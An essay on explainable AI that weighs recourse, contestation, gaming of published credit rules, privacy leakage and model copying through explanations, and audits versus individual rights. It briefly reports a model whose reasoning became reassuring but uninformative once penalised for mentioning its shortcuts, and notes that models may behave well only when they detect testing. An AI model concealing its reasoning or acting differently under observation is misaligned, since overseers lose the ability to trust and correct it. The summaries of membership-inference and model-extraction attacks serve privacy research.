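An explanation that serves one aim can damage another, and for some aims explanation isn't the best tool. A patient choosing between two treatments needs to know what each would probably do to her, while a regulator checking the system that advises her needs thousands of past forecasts and their outcomes. Giving her that data would not help her choose and would expose other patients' records. Pedreschi and colleagues wrote their list as if opening the black box would serve every aim at once.

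### Reassurance and challenge

A lender benefits from explanations that satisfy people, while an applicant with grounds for complaint needs one that exposes the lender's mistake. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast this situation with cooperative ones, such as a company developing a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. A lender that expects a challenge has an incentive to choose an explanation that nobody can contest.

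A lender can choose a convenient explanation without lying, because methods often disagree about the same decision. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's record, one version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave the most weight to the ninth. The lender could run all four and send whichever result looked least likely to cause trouble.

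Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough access to test an explanation properly would do better to test the decisions directly. This underrates counterfactuals. A court's expert can test one by making the change it describes to the applicant's record, running the record through the lender's model and seeing whether the decision changes. However, this would show only that the counterfactual was true, not whether the lender had chosen it over a more embarrassing one.

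A regulator could ease the conflict by specifying the explanation method in advance. American lenders would have less room to pick convenient reasons if Regulation B prescribed one comparison group instead of allowing two. Long-term dealings also help because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, an explanation can earn trust only if the recipient can test it and the provider will still be around to face the consequences if it is false. A single refused applicant rarely meets these conditions, but a consumer group that collects letters from the same lender every year might.

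Companies also face this conflict internally. When Google accidentally penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts, the model's reasoning became more reassuring and less informative.

### Openness and gaming

Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a university used this fact to select students, parents could buy books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and models the problem as a game with two moves.

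The lender, in this case, first publishes a rule f, which gives a record +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Each person then replaces their record x with the record x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of making the change. Going from refusal to approval is worth 2, so people change their records only if the cheapest route to approval costs less than 2. The lender succeeds to the extent that it classifies people correctly according to their original records.

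The invented lender approves scores of at least 1.7 and adds 0.04 for each thousand euros of income. Suppose applicants can raise their recorded income by working overtime for a few months before they apply, and each extra thousand euros takes effort valued at 0.25 in the model's units. They will add up to 8,000 euros, which raises their score by up to 0.32 points. A lender that foresees this can raise its cutoff by 0.32, to 2.02.

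| Original score | Right decision | With a published cutoff of 1.7 | With a published cutoff of 2.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Refuse | Overtime would cost 2.5: refused | Overtime would cost 4.5: refused |
| 1.5 | Refuse | Overtime costs 1.25: approved | Overtime would cost 3.25: refused |
| 1.8 | Approve | Approved without overtime | Overtime costs 1.4: approved |
| 2.1 | Approve | Approved without overtime | Approved without overtime |

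The higher cutoff restores the right decisions, but somebody with a score of 1.8 now has to work overtime to get a loan she already deserved. The woman with somebody else's default on her record would be in this position once she got it removed. If she can't work overtime because she has children to look after, the lender will refuse her again.

Simulations suggest that gaming can make a model little better than guessing. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reuses the experimental setting of Hardt and colleagues, in which guessing would be right half the time. Once people could respond to the rule, the accuracy of a model that ignored gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, while one that correctly anticipated it reached about 80%.

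The damage was smaller in an experiment with real people. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders' apps do there. The app offered some of them up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Revealing the rule behind the predictions reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, and that of models designed to withstand gaming by about 8%.

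These figures are only a rough guide to lending. Phone use explained about 2% of the variation in people's incomes to begin with. The researchers also discussed with participants how to change their phone habits, which ordinary borrowers would have to work out for themselves. But borrowers have more time to learn and more money at stake.

Björkegren and colleagues also estimate from the experiment that someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game a system found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. No single cutoff can correct for such differences. If overtime cost one of the lender's applicants 0.1 per thousand euros instead of 0.25, that person could start with a score of 1.3 and still pass the cutoff of 2.02.

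Gaming and real improvement both raise a borrower's score, but only improvement makes the borrower more likely to repay. A few months of overtime barely changes the chance of repayment, whereas a lasting pay rise increases it. Hardt and colleagues leave improvement out of their model, so approving someone who had become a better borrower would count as a mistake. A lender has less to fear from disclosing its rule if the rule relies on things that affect repayment, because people who respond to it become better customers.

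The risk of gaming also depends on how easily people can change each feature. In Kenya, paying people an extra cent per text message led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while paying an extra cent for each person they called in working hours raised the number of people they called by only half a person. Defaults are even harder to remove. A lender therefore runs little risk of gaming if it tells applicants which defaults it has on record, which is the information the woman with the wrong record needs.

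Secrecy is a poor alternative because, as Hardt and colleagues note, rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Every letter that tells an applicant what income would be enough reveals part of the rule. Some companies keep their rules secret and retrain their models as people adapt, but in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this approach sometimes worked badly and never stabilized.

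### Other people's data and the company's model

An explanation given to one person can reveal information about others, because the model learned from their records. Researchers often measure this risk by trying to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, finding out that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

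Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested explanations that measure how sharply a model's output responds to each feature. These explanations helped to identify members of the training set for data on shopping habits and Texas hospital stays. They didn't help with images, or with census and diabetes records, which have far fewer features. LIME, which they tested on a smaller scale, did no better than guessing.

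Memorising seems to be part of the reason. The Texas model was right on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. Companies can therefore reduce the risk by preventing models from memorising, which they should want to do anyway.

Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME seems safe because it tests the model on unrealistic, invented people, which also lets a dishonest owner manipulate LIME's explanations. An explanation that reveals nothing about the cases a model has memorised may also leave out how the model really works.

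Explanations that show real training records are much riskier. They are easy to understand but can breach privacy, as Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) note in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In some cases, Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the whole training set. Members of minorities faced a high risk because unusual records tend to influence a model more.

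The reassuring result for images did not hold up in later work. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found up to 74.9% more leakage than an earlier attack had revealed. They also found that adding noise to explanations, limiting extreme values and hiding parts of them cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. That is encouraging for images, but noise might make a refusal letter false, for example by changing the income it gives as sufficient from 40,000 euros to 39,000.

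Training a model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, also gives some protection. According to *Explanations Leak* (2026), counterfactuals can substantially weaken that protection, though private training doesn't necessarily make the explanations worse.

Explanations can also reveal the model itself. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) used 10 explanations to copy a network that reads handwritten digits, and the copy reached 95% accuracy. Reaching that accuracy from the network's answers alone took 1,000 queries. A single counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear rule like the invented lender's if the lender measures distance in a straight line, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). If the lender instead adds up the changes in each feature,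 as Wachter and colleagues recommend, an outsider needs one more counterfactual than there are features, which is four for this lender.

A competitor who wants to copy the lender's model would therefore collect the same letters as a watchdog platform that wants to expose discrimination. No technical defence can stop one and allow the other, because they differ only in purpose. Giving trusted auditors more access than the public would work better. European courts and data protection authorities already do something similar when they examine a disputed trade secret themselves.

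Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Switching explanations off may not help, since an attacker can sometimes construct them from the model's answers. An attacker may also obtain an explanation the company wrote for somebody else, so companies should protect explanations as carefully as other personal data.

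Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to measure how much more an attacker can learn with an explanation than without it. Companies that cite privacy as a reason not to explain decisions should have to meet the same standard. In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, combining explanations with a model's other outputs revealed no more than the most revealing output did alone.

Secrecy can harm privacy too. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people can't give informed consent to the use of their data if nobody can tell them what a system does with it. Explaining CK's score would have protected her control over her own data. The privacy risk of explaining it falls on the other people whose records trained the model, and a company can reduce that risk while still giving her an explanation.

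### Common standards and individual readers

According to CORDIS, the right format and language for an explanation depend on whether the reader is a developer, an expert in the field, a layperson or a legal auditor. Tailoring explanations to each reader conflicts with industrial standards, because inspectors and customers can compare products only if suppliers describe them in the same terms.

Individual letters raise the same difficulty. A lender might help applicants by adapting its advice to each person's circumstances, but a consumer group with a thousand such letters couldn't easily tell whether the lender judges people differently or only writes to them differently.

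The lender could separate the two functions. A standard section would list the score, the cutoff, and each item of data the lender used, with its effect. A personal section would give advice. The standard section would have to be short, or people would ignore it as they do online privacy policies.

### Accuracy, control and collective interests

By 2023 the Pisa group hoped that explanation would both improve people's decisions and preserve their autonomy. These aims conflict when the machine makes better decisions than the person. In the earlier example of 30 disagreements, following the AI every time gave the most correct answers, so independent judgement reduced accuracy.

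The conflict is easier to settle when a decision combines a question of fact with a question of values. A patient benefits little from a doctor's independence if it makes the doctor more likely to miss a tumour, but she has a lot to lose if the AI system also decides which risks she should accept. Doctors keep their skills up by practising without AI, but this also exposes patients to a few more mistakes.

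Giving people direct control can create a different problem. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, points out that to adjust a system that selects their news well, people have to translate their values into quantities, such as how much weight to give recent or popular stories. König argues that they must learn to see themselves as the system does, which extends the measuring of people that such control was supposed to limit. This objection applies more strongly to a panel of 20 sliders than to a button that turns the recommendations off.

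König also cites research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether people have gained any control.

Individual choices can also work against collective interests. Each reader may prefer news that confirms what they already think, but a democracy works better if citizens come across other views. Markets have a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and the employer truthfully tells each rejected applicant that one more qualification would have been enough. If all 900 get the qualification and reapply for the next 100 jobs, at least 800 of them will fail again, because the advice can't work for all of them at once.

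A company can't resolve this conflict with better explanations. Legislators have to decide which interests individuals may trade away, and employers have to say how many places they have.

### What each aim requires

Explanations with different aims are for different readers, and they need different content and tests of success. The table lists recourse and contestation separately because they need different information. It also includes the later aim of calibrated trust.

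| Aim | Main audience | What the explanation must contain | How to test whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The applicant | Changes within reach, and how long the advice holds | How many people succeed after following it, and how soon |
| Contestation | The applicant and their adviser | The full record, including facts that embarrass the lender | How many known errors people find and get corrected |
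| Right of explanation | The person concerned, and a court if necessary | The procedure actually applied, in plain language | Whether people can tell which data counted, and whether an expert confirms it |
| Industrial standards | Engineers and inspectors | Technical faults and the conditions in which they occur | Whether the repaired product does better on new data |
| Calibrated trust | Whoever uses the output | Signs that this particular output may be wrong | Whether correct reliance rises and overreliance falls |
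| Exposing discrimination | Regulators, journalists and courts | Patterns across many people, by group | Whether investigators find differences planted in advance |
| Alignment | Developers and auditors | What the system responds to, including in rare cases | Whether auditors find hidden behaviours planted in advance |
| Autonomy | Whoever has to choose or plan | Options and consequences, before the choice | Whether people notice attempts to steer them, and choose by their own values |

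A letter stating that an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough might pass the test for recourse, but it fails the test for contestation because it leaves out the default. It would also be almost useless to a regulator checking for discrimination. A file with the full formula and 10,000 past decisions would help the regulator, but an applicant couldn't use it, and the other 9,999 people might reasonably object. Combining everything in a longer letter would make it harder to read and leak more information.

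### A right to better decisions

*Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) argues that people need better decisions more than they need explanations. A right to an explanation puts the work on the person the system has harmed. Few ordinary people ask companies for the data held about them, and those who use such requests effectively are mostly journalists and insiders. An explanation also tends to arrive after the damage, and explaining a decision about one person rarely reveals a bias that is visible only across many people.

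They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that is too hard to use creates the illusion of a remedy. The same has already happened with online consent, which was meant to protect people but now mostly gives companies formal permission to do what they want.

Edwards and Veale give more attention to measures that don't depend on individuals. Under the GDPR, organisations must assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin, which can stop a bad system before it affects anyone. The regulation also lets people authorise an organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states can allow organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. Secure archives could hold models and data for outside experts to examine.

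Some of these measures have weaknesses. Companies don't have to publish their impact assessments. Certifiers earn their fees from the companies they certify, so they have reason to be lenient. TrustE, which certified American companies' handling of personal data, had a long history of overlooking members' major breaches or punishing them lightly. The outside auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire could face the same temptation.

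The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. Careful trials justified these treatments, while plausible theories have often misled doctors. London concluded that patients should want evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate for a particular task, and that demanding an explanation as well could deprive them of a better system.

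This is persuasive where good trials are possible, but aspirin is the same molecule every year, whereas a supplier may update an AI model several times between trials. The pneumonia model also shows that the type of test matters. It predicted deaths well in existing records, so it would have passed an accuracy test. A trial in which hospitals used it to choose whom to treat might have revealed the problem with asthma, but only after patients had suffered. Reading the model revealed the problem sooner, without putting patients at risk.

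Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people want it mainly to achieve other ends, such as preventing discrimination. Researchers can often pursue those ends directly, for example by examining a model's training data and results. Her argument is stronger for some aims than for others.

Checks for discrimination should usually start with outcomes. People could see which neighbourhoods Amazon had left out without knowing the program's logic. The logic becomes important when the company offers a justification or engineers have to decide what to repair.

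Tests in new conditions are a more reliable way to check product safety than explanations are. The COVID models' results in Spain were reason enough not to use the models. Explanations are still useful for finding out why a model failed and for catching shortcuts that such tests miss.

For trust, a system's track record and a good confidence score may be enough, unless the user can easily check the explanation.

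Appeals and audits correct different mistakes. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, including 300 whose records show a default by someone else with the same name. If one in ten of those wrongly refused appeals and wins, the lender corrects 50 decisions. An auditor who investigates 500 randomly chosen refusals should find about 25 mistakes, about 15 of them from mixed-up names. Fixing how the lender matches names then helps all 300 people.

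This supports Edwards and Veale, but an auditor who only reads the files will see a default and think the refusal correct. The applicant knows better, but she can object only if somebody tells her what is in her record. Appeals also correct about 20 of the 200 mistakes with no common cause, compared with 10 for the audit.

Individual requests can also start a collective investigation, as they did with Uber's drivers. Edwards and Veale accept that individual rights have a place, and the European court's judgment in CK's case has since strengthened the right to an explanation. No audit or test can replace that right where the law or fairness entitles a person to reasons. A court can still protect people when no explanation is available. In a Scottish case from 1993 about compensation for land, a tribunal doubted a computer's calculation and disregarded it because nobody had shown how the program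 produced it. A rule like that would give companies a strong incentive to explain their systems.

Developers have good reason to check a model's alignment with both behavioural tests and tools that examine its internals, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

Of these aims, autonomy depends most on information that other means can't provide. An audit can make the selection of government employees fairer, and an appeal can correct a mistake, but a student can't learn the selection criteria from either in time to plan her courses.
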